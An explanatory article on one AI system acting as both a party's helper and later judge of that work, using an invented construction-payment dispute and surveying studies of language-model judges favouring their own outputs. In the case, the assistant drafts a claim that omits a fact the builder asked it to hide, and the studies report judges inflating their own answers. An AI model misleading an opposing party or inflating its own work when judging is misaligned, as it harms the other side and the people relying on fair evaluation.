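# When one AI system both assists a party and later judges that party's work

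## How one AI system comes to hold both roles

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, do two kinds of work that people have usually kept apart. As a helper, a model drafts a legal claim, fixes a piece of software, polishes a job application, or takes in one side's account of a dispute. As a judge, it scores an answer, ranks applicants, approves a code change, or proposes who should win a case. The work being judged, such as a brief, patch or application, is the artifact. A conflict of roles arises when one system does both jobs in the same matter. Courts and arbitrators have old rules for this conflict among people. With AI, even defining "one system" is harder, because a single model can run in many copies at once, and by default no copy retains anything from another's conversation.

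### The builder's case

In an invented case, a builder and a homeowner manage a house extension through an online platform for construction projects. The job finishes nine weeks late, and the homeowner withholds the last $48,000. The builder asks the platform's AI assistant to help write a claim for late payment. Partway through, the builder tells the assistant that the site stood empty for about three of the nine weeks because the crew was on another job. The homeowner doesn't know this, and the builder asks the assistant to leave it out. The finished claim is tidy and polite, attributes the delay to the homeowner's late changes to the window order, and omits the empty weeks. The homeowner writes her reply herself. Neither side wants to pay lawyers, so both agree to let the platform's assistant decide the claim based on the documents.

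The remark about the crew is a confidence, which is information a party gives the helper in private and does not expect the other side or the judge to receive. The claim, the homeowner's letter and their attachments make up the record, which is the material that both sides have seen and could answer, and that a judge should use to decide.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), an AI arbitrator now handles two-party construction disputes using only documents. The American Arbitration Association (2026) has since added a simulator that gives one party, alone, a predicted decision using "the same reasoning and analysis" as the AI arbitrator. The two tools are separate, according to the association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator*, and a human arbitrator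 reviews, signs and issues every award. In the builder's case, by contrast, one system is both the private helper and the judge, and no person checks the result.

### Weights, context and stored memory

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Conversations do not change the weights. They store the model's general knowledge and its habits, including the phrasings it tends to use, how it lays out an argument, and what it treats as signs of a good answer.

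The context is all the text available to the model when it produces an answer, including the product's instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, as distinct from the training data. The application resends all of it at every turn. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the limit for the company's flagship models at a million tokens (pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application asks the model for a summary and replaces the original with it, which may lose details. A fresh context contains none of the earlier conversation. If the builder's assistant is given one, nothing in its weights preserves the remark about the crew.

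Stored memory complicates this. A product saves notes about a user or a task and places them in later contexts, often before the user types anything. Early versions mostly saved notes in response to a cue such as "remember this". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer method in which a background process draws on many past chats and saves details that came up in passing, without being asked.

### How a language model judges

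To have a model judge a piece of work, someone writes a prompt containing the work and instructions for assessing it. The model then generates the verdict the way it generates any other text. It has no separate component for judging, so its drafting habits can also affect its verdicts.

The judging prompt usually takes one of a few forms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a template for a single score, in which the model explains its reasoning and then rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Another template gives the model two responses, A and B, and asks it to pick the better one. Either template can include a reference answer, which is useful when the model may lack the facts. In the builder's case, the model could score how well the documents support payment in full, or choose between the builder's and the homeowner's accounts of the delay.

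A rubric is a list of criteria. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes it as a way to break overall quality into fine-grained parts that a reader can inspect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a customer-service agent handling a refund, where one criterion is whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. A rubric for the building dispute might ask whether the builder gave notice of each delay in time, whether the homeowner confirmed the window changes in writing, and whether the site diary accounts for all nine weeks. These questions leave less room for taste than "which side is more convincing?", but the judge still has to decide whether a vague diary entry "accounts for" a week.

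People use models this way largely because of cost. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert human graders remain the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. Simple text-matching software fails when a correct answer is worded unexpectedly. Dev, Paskov and colleagues add that choosing between two answers is of limited use when there is no second answer or when the grader needs a finer scale. Anthropic also lists drawbacks of using a model as a grader: its grades vary from run to run, vague rubrics make them less consistent, and somebody has to check them against human grades.

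### Five degrees of "the same system"

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes several things a person might be talking to when they talk to an AI: the abstract model, one run of it on a machine, the conversation thread, and the scaffold (the surrounding software that supplies instructions, tools and documents). Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for something close to the thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. On that view, a fresh copy of the assistant is not the entity that helped the builder. But the fresh copy still has all the drafting habits of the old one, so the view doesn't settle the conflict of roles, though it may well be right about identity. It is more useful to ask what passes from helper to judge, and the answer differs across five degrees of sameness between the two.

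One system can come to hold both roles in the same conversation, when the builder's chat continues and someone types "now decide the claim". The draft, the abandoned versions, the assistant's confidence and every position it took all carry over. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that writes and grades within one reply from a model that grades in a later turn, where its work appears as something it has already said. But in a long chat, a summary may have replaced the early turns, and the empty weeks might then be reduced to half a line or left out.

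**Same stored memory.** The judge starts a new chat, but the product inserts notes saved from earlier chats. These notes contain only some of the earlier information, and the parties do not fully control which parts. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives an example close to the builder's, in which a user mentions that a deadline moved and the next conversation already has that fact. By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health or religion, but it does save project details and ongoing work, and an idle crew seems to count as a project detail. Deleting the conversation does not delete the notes that came from it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives a similar warning and adds that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply, so the homeowner could not rely on that list to reveal an old note.

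Both companies offer ways to limit this, including separate memory for each project and temporary chats that leave no notes. A temporary chat on ChatGPT can still use existing memories, though, unless the user picks the unpersonalized option at the start. Memory normally belongs to a user's account or a shared workspace, so an outside arbitration body that runs its own copy of the model would not ordinarily receive the builder's notes.

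The same model may assist a party and later judge that party's work in a fresh context. The only information about the dispute that carries over is what is in the record, but all of the model's habits carry over. According to *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the preferences that shape what a model writes are the same ones that guide its scores.

**Same model family.** A family is a set of models from one developer that share training methods or data, such as the larger and smaller versions of GPT. Li and colleagues expect models in a family to have correlated preferences, because they usually share an architecture and learned from much of the same text. They also describe inheritance, in which a developer builds one model from another or trains it on the other's outputs. Inheritance can also link models from different companies, but outsiders often can't tell when it has,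 because most developers do not disclose their training data.

**Same provider.** The provider is the company that runs the service, and it may use models from more than one family. Harvey, a legal-AI company, runs models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on its platform, according to Legal Support Network's *Why Harvey is multi-model by design*. If the helper and judge are different models on one platform, their habits may differ, but they share accounts, logs and standing instructions. They can also share memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announces a single memory for the company's chat product and for Cowork, its product for handing over whole tasks. Information can also pass more slowly, through training. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. A later model is unlikely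 to repeat one remark about a crew as a fact about this builder, but the builder would no longer control where the remark went.

These degrees do not follow a simple order. A model can receive notes from another model without sharing its weights. Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing memories from other companies' assistants, so the builder's confidence could reach a model with entirely different habits. Two rival legal products may also send their work to the same underlying model, and a homeowner who checks only the names on the two websites would see no connection. Researchers sometimes settle for the company as a workable boundary. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models, drops any judge from the same vendor family as the model under test. That rule is sensible for a ranking, but it can't catch inheritance between vendors.

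### Three channels of distortion

What passes from helper to judge can bend the decision in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

One channel is self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own model's output more than the quality of that output warrants. The assistant wrote the builder's claim but not the homeowner's letter, so a judge with the same writing habits may find the claim clearer and better reasoned, and treat that as evidence about who caused the delay. The strength of this preference varies between models and between ways of measuring it. It can arise without any prior knowledge of the dispute, so giving the judge a fresh context does not prevent it.

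Commitment to an earlier act can also bias a judge. Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-attribution bias" for a judge's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own earlier act. Unlike a taste in prose, this bias would give the same claim, word for word, a different rating depending on where in the conversation it appears. In the builder's chat, the assistant has already written that the window changes caused the delay, so ruling for the homeowner there would mean contradicting its own earlier statement. Khullar and colleagues compare this bias with findings that people put more into a failing course of action because they began it and remember their past choices as better than they were. The behaviour is similar, but the cause inside a model may be quite different.

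The judge may also have private knowledge, which in this case works against the party it helped. With the builder's private remark in its context, the judge may cut three weeks from the builder's claim on a ground the homeowner never raised and the builder never had a chance to explain. The site may have stood empty partly because the windows had not come, for example. If the judge sets the remark aside, it has to write a finding that it has reason to think is wrong. A private remark could easily have hurt the homeowner instead. If the builder had typed that the homeowner cheated her last two contractors, she would face an accusation she could neither see nor answer.

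Human institutions generally treat both an earlier role in a matter and private knowledge of it as reasons to step aside. Under the U.S. Code's *Disqualification of justice, judge, or magistrate judge*, a federal judge must withdraw for "personal knowledge of disputed evidentiary facts" or for having served as a lawyer in the matter while in private practice. The International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest (IBA, 2024) list having given a party legal advice on the dispute as a conflict for an arbitrator. Med-arb is an exception. It starts as mediation and becomes binding arbitration if the mediation fails, and the same person often hears the parties' confidences and then decides the dispute.

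The way models work suggests which channels each degree of sameness leaves open, before any experiment.

| Helper and judge share | Preference for own kind of text | Commitment to an earlier act | Private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Open | Open | Open, unless a summary lost the detail |
| Stored memory | Open if the model is also the same | Possible, if a note records who drafted the claim | Open for whatever the notes contain |
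| The model, in a fresh context | Open | Closed, unless the model recognises its own work | Closed |
| The model family | Partly open | Mostly closed | Closed |
| Only the provider | Mostly closed, barring inheritance | Mostly closed | Open only through shared memory or logs |

In the builder's case, taste and commitment favour the builder, while the confidence counts against them. These channels might roughly cancel out and produce a sensible sum of money, but neither party could know that, and the stated reasons for the sum would not be the real ones.

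### The helper's honest advantage

An AI system that rates its own work highly may be right, so a high rating alone is not evidence of bias. The builder's assistant has read the contract, the emails and the site diary, and it may have produced a claim that is better supported than the homeowner's letter. Khullar and colleagues note that a model can prefer its own outputs for benign reasons. For example, a stronger model more reliably picks the better answer, or developers may have built different values into their models.

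Separating the advantage from the distortion takes a different comparison for each channel. For taste in text, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from the judge, such as a test the software must pass or the verdict of independent experts. They can then check whether the judge favors the text more than that measure justifies. Commitment is easier to isolate because researchers can show the judge the same claim once as its own earlier turn and once as an outside document. Any gap in the ratings can't come from the claim's quality.

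Private knowledge fits this scheme less well. One can delete the confidential information from the context and see whether the decision changes, but a change would not show that the information had made the decision worse. The builder's crew was on another job, and a judge that takes this into account may determine more accurately what happened on the site. Even if the decision is more accurate, the objection remains that the homeowner and the builder agreed to a decision based on the record.

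## Measuring whether a model favours its own work

A judge may be right to prefer its own model's answer, so counting how often it does so isn't enough to reveal self-preference bias. Researchers also need to estimate how many of those preferences are correct, and since 2024 much of the argument has been about how to do that.

For *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one from another model or a person, and asked which was better. They asked every question twice, with the order reversed, because position alone can affect a model's choice. Llama 2 changed its choice in 89% of cases when the order changed, and GPT-4 in 25%. After averaging over both orders, they still found that the models favoured their own summaries.

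Panickssery and colleagues list the lack of a check on quality among their limitations, but they had some indirect evidence. Suppose GPT-4 puts the chance that its own summary beats GPT-3.5's at 70%, and GPT-3.5 puts the chance that its own beats GPT-4's at 55%. The two figures add up to 125%, so at least one judge is too generous to itself. The real sums also exceeded 100%. Such a sum can't show which judge is too generous, or whether the cause is bias or a difference in taste.

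### Justified and harmful self-votes

The problem is easier on tasks with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models judge answers to maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and small programming tasks, where a marking key or a test run shows which answers are correct. They looked closely at pairs with exactly one correct answer, where a judge that votes for its own answer is either right or wrong.

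One measure is the share of a judge's self-votes (votes for its own answer) that were right. For Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, this was 97% on maths problems. Another measure is how often the judge picked its own answer when that answer was the wrong one of the pair. For the same model and problems, this was 86%. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it votes for itself in all 96 and in 3 of the other 4. Then 97% of its self-votes are right, even though it picked its own answer in 75% of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

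Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across tasks. But the stronger models favoured their own wrong answers more often, particularly on maths and factual questions. Such a judge would handle most building claims well but would be bad at catching the helper's errors, which are the ones that cost the homeowner money.

It is less clear that authorship has anything to do with these persistent votes. A model that got a problem wrong lacked something it needed to solve it, and will probably lack the same thing when it marks the answers.

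### Splitting the bias into parts

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, build their objection on this point. They consider a judge that compares its own answer with a reference answer from another model, over many questions, and define four quantities:

- SP, the self-preference score, is the average probability with which the judge votes for its own answer.
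- Acc, its accuracy, is the share of questions on which its own answer really is the better one, according to a marking key or independent judges.
- LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability of a self-vote on the questions where its own answer is better.
- ILSP, illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability of a self-vote on the questions where its own answer is worse.

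The bias is the gap between the votes a model gives itself and the votes it deserves, or SP − Acc. SP consists of Acc × LSP, from the questions the model should win, plus (1 − Acc) × ILSP, from the questions it should lose. Subtracting Acc from that sum gives:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The product before the minus sign is credit that the model's answers got but didn't earn, and the product after the minus sign is credit that they earned but didn't get.

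Suppose a model's answer is the better one on 60 of 100 questions, so Acc is 0.6. Suppose also that ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.9. The model votes for its own answer on 40 × 0.4 = 16 of the 40 questions it should lose, and fails to do so on 60 × 0.1 = 6 of the 60 it should win. Its answers get 70 votes when they should get 60, so the bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

A judge can show a positive bias on this measure without favouring its own work. If it decides by coin flip, its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, and the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. If its own answers deserve to win only 30% of the time, its measured bias towards itself is 0.20.

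### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues' remedy is to change the author and keep everything else. They take each question on which the judge's own answer was worse than the reference. They then find another model whose answer was also worse than that reference, and have the judge compare the two. The judge is as weak on the subject as before, but its own work is no longer in the comparison. Self-preference is whatever extra support the judge's own answer received:

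Self-preference = (probability of a vote for its own worse answer) − (probability of a vote for another model's worse answer)

In the example, the model picks its own worse answers 40% of the time. If it picks other models' worse answers 35% of the time, only 5 percentage points are self-preference on those questions. Of the 16 undeserved votes, 14 would then have gone to any similarly bad answer, and 2 depended on who wrote it.

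With this control in place, Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. The reruns cover 9 datasets and 16 models. In the abstract, they tie their best-known figure, 89.6%, to the findings that survive the control, but in the introduction they describe it as the share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty accounts for.

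Their results table supports the introduction. Each of its 54 rows pairs a judge with a dataset and gives the percentage by which the measured preference falls once they subtract the other models' win rate. The falls average 93.5% over all 54 rows and 89.6% over the 50 that don't involve news summaries, so other models' worse answers won about nine-tenths as often as the judge's own. In the worked example, the ratio is 35 to 40, or 87.5%. Separately, 28 of the 54 findings remain statistically significant.

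Judges differ, so the average does not show that nine-tenths of every judge's self-preference is illusory. In 21 rows the difference was zero or negative, meaning that the judge favoured its own worse answers no more than other models' worse answers. In the 28 significant rows the difference averaged about 10 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42% of the time. Three of the larger Qwen models had gaps of 13 to 19 points on the same test.

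The control also has weaknesses. Two answers that both lose to the reference may lose by very different margins. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it backed other models' losing summaries about 20 percentage points more often than its own. But those models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were newer, and their losing summaries may have been better. Strong judges also make few mistakes, so the samples are small. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B, for example, is based on 20 questions.

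Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter matching, averaging over maths, facts and code. When they used only the two models closest to the judge in ability, the remaining preference fell from 13 points to 8 for Qwen2.5-72B and from 12 to 4 for Qwen2.5-32B. When they used replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, the remaining preference was 8 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 12 for Qwen2.5-32B. This last comparison is the most informative because both answers share a conclusion, so whatever the judge favours must lie in the text around it.

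With the control applied, the evidence for a popular remedy is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges back their own mistakes less often when they write out their reasoning before the verdict. In the rerun, reasoning lowered the remaining preference on MMLU for all five judges tested. On maths, however, the preference rose for two Qwen models, from 9 points to 19 for the 7B version and from −3 to 18 for the 14B.

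### Other ways to correct for quality

Human ratings can stand in for a marking key when a task has none. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected ratings from three trained people for each of 5,364 answers by nine models, and had the same nine models rate the answers as well. They then fitted an equation, which in simplified form is:

Judge's score = a + b × (human score) + g × (own) + f × (family)

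Here a is the judge's general leniency, and b is how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer and 0 if not, so g is the bonus for the judge's own work. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it, so f is the bonus for that model's work. In the paper's illustration, b is 0.8, g is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. The judge then gives an answer that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it, and 0.65 if the judge's model did.

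The bonus for own work was positive for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. Claude and GPT judges also gave a bonus to other models from their own family. These bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale where average scores mostly fell between 0.9 and 1.0, but the differences between good models are just as small.

The equation assumes that the judge's tastes match those of humans except for self-preference. If a judge likes long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, g will include that difference. Whether that counts as an error depends on how g is used. The homeowner would be worse off in either case, because their letter is short.

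In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make their main measurement without human ratings. Two separate models score every answer out of 10, and only pairs whose scores differ by 0.25 or less are kept. They measure how often a judge picks its own answer from these near-ties, then subtract a baseline taken from comparisons that exclude the judge's own answers. Across 20 models, the more capable judges were often no less biased than the others, and sometimes more so. The method is inexpensive, but it relies on two scoring models to establish equal quality, and their scores correlate at only 0.66.

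In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges favour their own model's work when they grade against a rubric instead of giving an overall impression. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a given test. They then divided the rate at which a judge passed its own model's failures by the rate at which it passed failures from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple instructions the ratios ran from about 1 to 1.5, and only two of the twelve judges were clearly above 1. On code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, even though GPT-5 judged 97% of the items correctly.

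That figure of 20 is open to Roytburg and colleagues' objection. GPT-5's code tends to fail a test when the model has misread the task or overlooked an odd case, and GPT-5 will miss the failure for the same reason when it judges. Weaker models also fail easier tests, where GPT-5 can easily spot the error. Pombal and colleagues report that some self-preference remains when they control for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but the ratio is not adjusted for either. They also found, in a set of open models, that the bias was much worse when a judge chose between two answers than when it checked criteria one by one. In the builder's case, this is a reason to use a rubric rather than ask which account of the delay is more convincing.

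*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found almost no average preference among judges for their own selections. The raw scores showed a gap in favour of the judges' own selections, but it disappeared after the researchers excluded two judges whose inflated scores barely separated good work from bad, and adjusted for the quality of each model's selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. Individual judges still varied a good deal around the average, so the result doesn't show that any particular judge is free of the bias.

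### Eight recent models on medical questions

Many of the models in these studies are now old. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight much newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering platform. Each then judged all eight answers to every question, shown in random order without the models' names. It scored the answers on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 8.

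Their main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

Answer Rank Bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the judge whose model wrote the answer)

If the other seven judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. Writing well does not raise a model's bias score, since all the judges rank a good answer high.

The bias averaged +1.22 places across all questions and judges (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). It was positive for every judge but varied widely in size. The two middle columns of the table below follow from the win rates and biases that Ansari and colleagues report.

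| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

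The last column isn't a fair ranking of the models by bias. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its own ranking could raise them by only about one place, and it did so almost every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had far more room to raise its own. Counting self-votes would also mislead. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 19% of the time, but it still ranked its answers slightly higher than the other judges did.

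Scores and ranks can also disagree. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, out of 5, than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. It may give low scores to answers in general. Anyone who checked only its scores would have concluded that it judged its own answers harshly.

Ansari and colleagues then removed the five criteria for a sample of 100 questions. The bias was still +1.26, so the rubric wasn't causing it. When they told the judges which model had written each answer, on another 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15. On this evidence, hiding the names does very little to prevent bias, and taking the assistant's name off the builder's claim probably wouldn't help the homeowner much.

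They also had the eight models play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a ninth model as the patient. The judges ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias was about half as large as for single answers, between +0.53 and +0.62, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

The preference extended to siblings. On average, the two judges from a family ranked that family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each answer's own model, so it can't isolate the sibling's share. But combining it with the +1.22 gives a rough estimate that, compared with judges from other families, an answer gained about 1.4 places from its own model and about 1.2 from the sibling. A sibling looks like a poor substitute for an independent judge, at least on these questions.

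### Whether outside judges are enough of a control

Answer Rank Bias does address the version of Roytburg and colleagues' objection in which a judge ranks answers at random. Such a judge would place its own answers at 4.5 on average, which would give Claude Opus 5 a bias of about −2.5 and Qwen 3.8 27B a bias of about +2.5. Their measured biases are +0.97 and +0.32. The other judges rank GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle, so random ranking would give it almost no bias, but its measured bias is the largest of all.

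Answer Rank Bias can't distinguish favouritism from a mistake that a model makes both when answering and when judging. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. It recommends the drug in its answer, then ranks that answer first as a judge. The other seven judges, which don't share the error, rank the answer sixth. The model's Answer Rank Bias is +5, but it might have ranked the same bad advice from a competitor just as highly. Ansari and colleagues can't detect this because they compare different judges on the same answer. Keeping the judge and changing the author, as Roytburg and colleagues do, would expose it.

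They ran no swapped-answer control, but their rankings contain much of the data needed for one. For each of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, one could find another model's answer that the outside judges ranked equally low, and check whether Sol also ranks that answer higher than they did. The outside judges could also be wrong. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so on some questions a GPT judge may have disagreed with all the others because it was right about the medicine.

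This distinction matters less to the homeowner than to researchers. If the assistant misread the contract's notice clause when it drafted the builder's claim, and misreads it again as judge, she loses money whether or not authorship played a part. She would want to know how an unconnected judge would have treated the same claim, and Answer Rank Bias comes closer to measuring that. The swapped-answer test is more useful for choosing a remedy, because disguising who wrote the claim can remove only the part of the bias that depends on authorship. That part was small or absent for many of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested.

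## Why a model rates its own kind of text more highly

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a judge rates its own model's text more highly. The judge may find the text familiar, recognise it as its own, or see a label that names it as the author. It may also repeat a mistake that the model made when writing. If the cause is familiarity, the homeowner could close much of the gap by having the same assistant rewrite her letter, but better writing won't help her if the judge misreads the contract the way the helper did.

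### Familiar text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. The model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If three tokens in the homeowner's letter have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity, its reciprocal, is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If three tokens in the builder's claim each have a probability of 1/2, their perplexity is 2. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by picking tokens to which it gave high probability.

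Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find predictable (low-perplexity text), whoever wrote it, and that self-preference is a by-product. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

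Wataoka and colleagues then compared the judges' choices with the human votes at different gaps in perplexity between the two answers. Of the six open models they could test this way, four favoured the less surprising answer more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was much the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. These results are the main evidence for the familiarity account. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the test left out the judge with the most bias.

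If familiarity is the whole cause, self-preference should vanish among texts that are equally familiar. Pombal and colleagues checked this with nine open judges in their rubric study. For each judge, they took the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity and recalculated their ratio, in which 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 0.94 for simple instructions, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and 1.03 for medical chats. For code it was 1.48, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.61, so some self-preference remained. Familiarity could still explain this, because it varies within the quarter and a judge's own code may be among the most familiar outputs there.

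*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges from four open model families compared answers from those same families, with no model judging its own answers. On average, an answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the other judges. A judge's typical perplexity was about 2 on text from its own family and about 4 on text from other families.

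In one regression, the odds that a judge supported an answer were about 35% higher when the answer came from the judge's own model family. Controlling for the difference in likelihood between the two answers reduced this to about 12%, a 61% drop in the underlying coefficient. In a separate check, adding human verdicts on quality did not reduce the family effect.

Awuni and colleagues don't treat the 61% as a causal share, partly because coefficients in this kind of model can shift when a variable is added, regardless of what causes what. A model may also find a text familiar and rate it highly for the same underlying reason. For example, two sibling models that learned the same explanation of a tax rule would both assign it a high probability and judge it correct. Testing whether familiarity itself raises ratings would require varying how predictable a text is while keeping its quality fixed.

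### Recognised text

A judge might also favour a text because it recognises it as its own model's output. Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) tests recognition in four ways, showing the model either one text or a pair, in either the user's turn or the assistant's.

Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open judges whether they had written each output, then calculated the ratio separately for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and those they did not. A ratio below 1 means the judges passed their own failures less often than other models' failures. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for recognised outputs and 0.72 for unrecognised ones. The gap was smaller on medical chats, at 1.01 and 0.78. On simple instructions, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to tell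 apart.

The recognition account predicts the result on code, but the result doesn't show that recognition causes the leniency. Suppose a program meant to count the working days in a delay ignores public holidays. The judge labels the program as its own because it would have written the same thing, and passes it because it would have left out the holidays too. Both the label and the wrong verdict then come from how the judge would have written the program, and neither caused the other.

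A more informative test would use other models' code that the judge wrongly attributes to itself. If attributing code to itself makes the judge lenient, it should be lenient toward this code too. That result would not be conclusive, because the judge might attribute any competent-looking code to itself. Researchers would still need to change the attribution without changing the text.

### A label that says "yours"

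*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests how a judge's scores change when work is labelled as its own or another model's. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 pre-written sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models scored the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The experimenters then formed 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had given the two almost equal scores when it saw no label.

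The judge scored every selection again under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The labels did not name any model, because a model's reputation could also affect the scores. In an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge.

| Who really made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
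|---|---|---|
| The judge's model | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, and the true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points to selections labelled as its own and scored the others about the same. GPT-5.5 took 0.34 points off selections labelled as another model's and scored those labelled as its own about the same. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for both, but by less for selections labelled as its own.

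The experimenters repeated the test with 90 research proposals, after a separate model had made their style more uniform. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale, and its novelty and excitement scores by similar amounts, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12 points.

A judge's belief about who wrote a text can therefore change its verdict even when the text stays the same. This does not show that judges form such a belief without a label. In the unlabelled round, the same judges had almost no average preference for their own selections. Real names also seem to have a different effect from the word "your", since Ansari and colleagues found slightly less bias when they revealed the names.

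The paper also counts the unlabelled result as evidence against familiarity. Each model chose story elements in a recognisable pattern, and a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. A model's own choices should therefore have been familiar to it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the sentences came from a shared list and nobody measured their perplexity. If judges respond to familiar wording, that would not have led them to favour their own selections.

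### The same mistake twice

A judge may favor its own model's text because it repeats the mistakes the model made when writing. If so, it should accept its own model's wrong answers more readily than other models', even when it doesn't know who wrote them. Having the judge solve the problem from scratch should not help much either.

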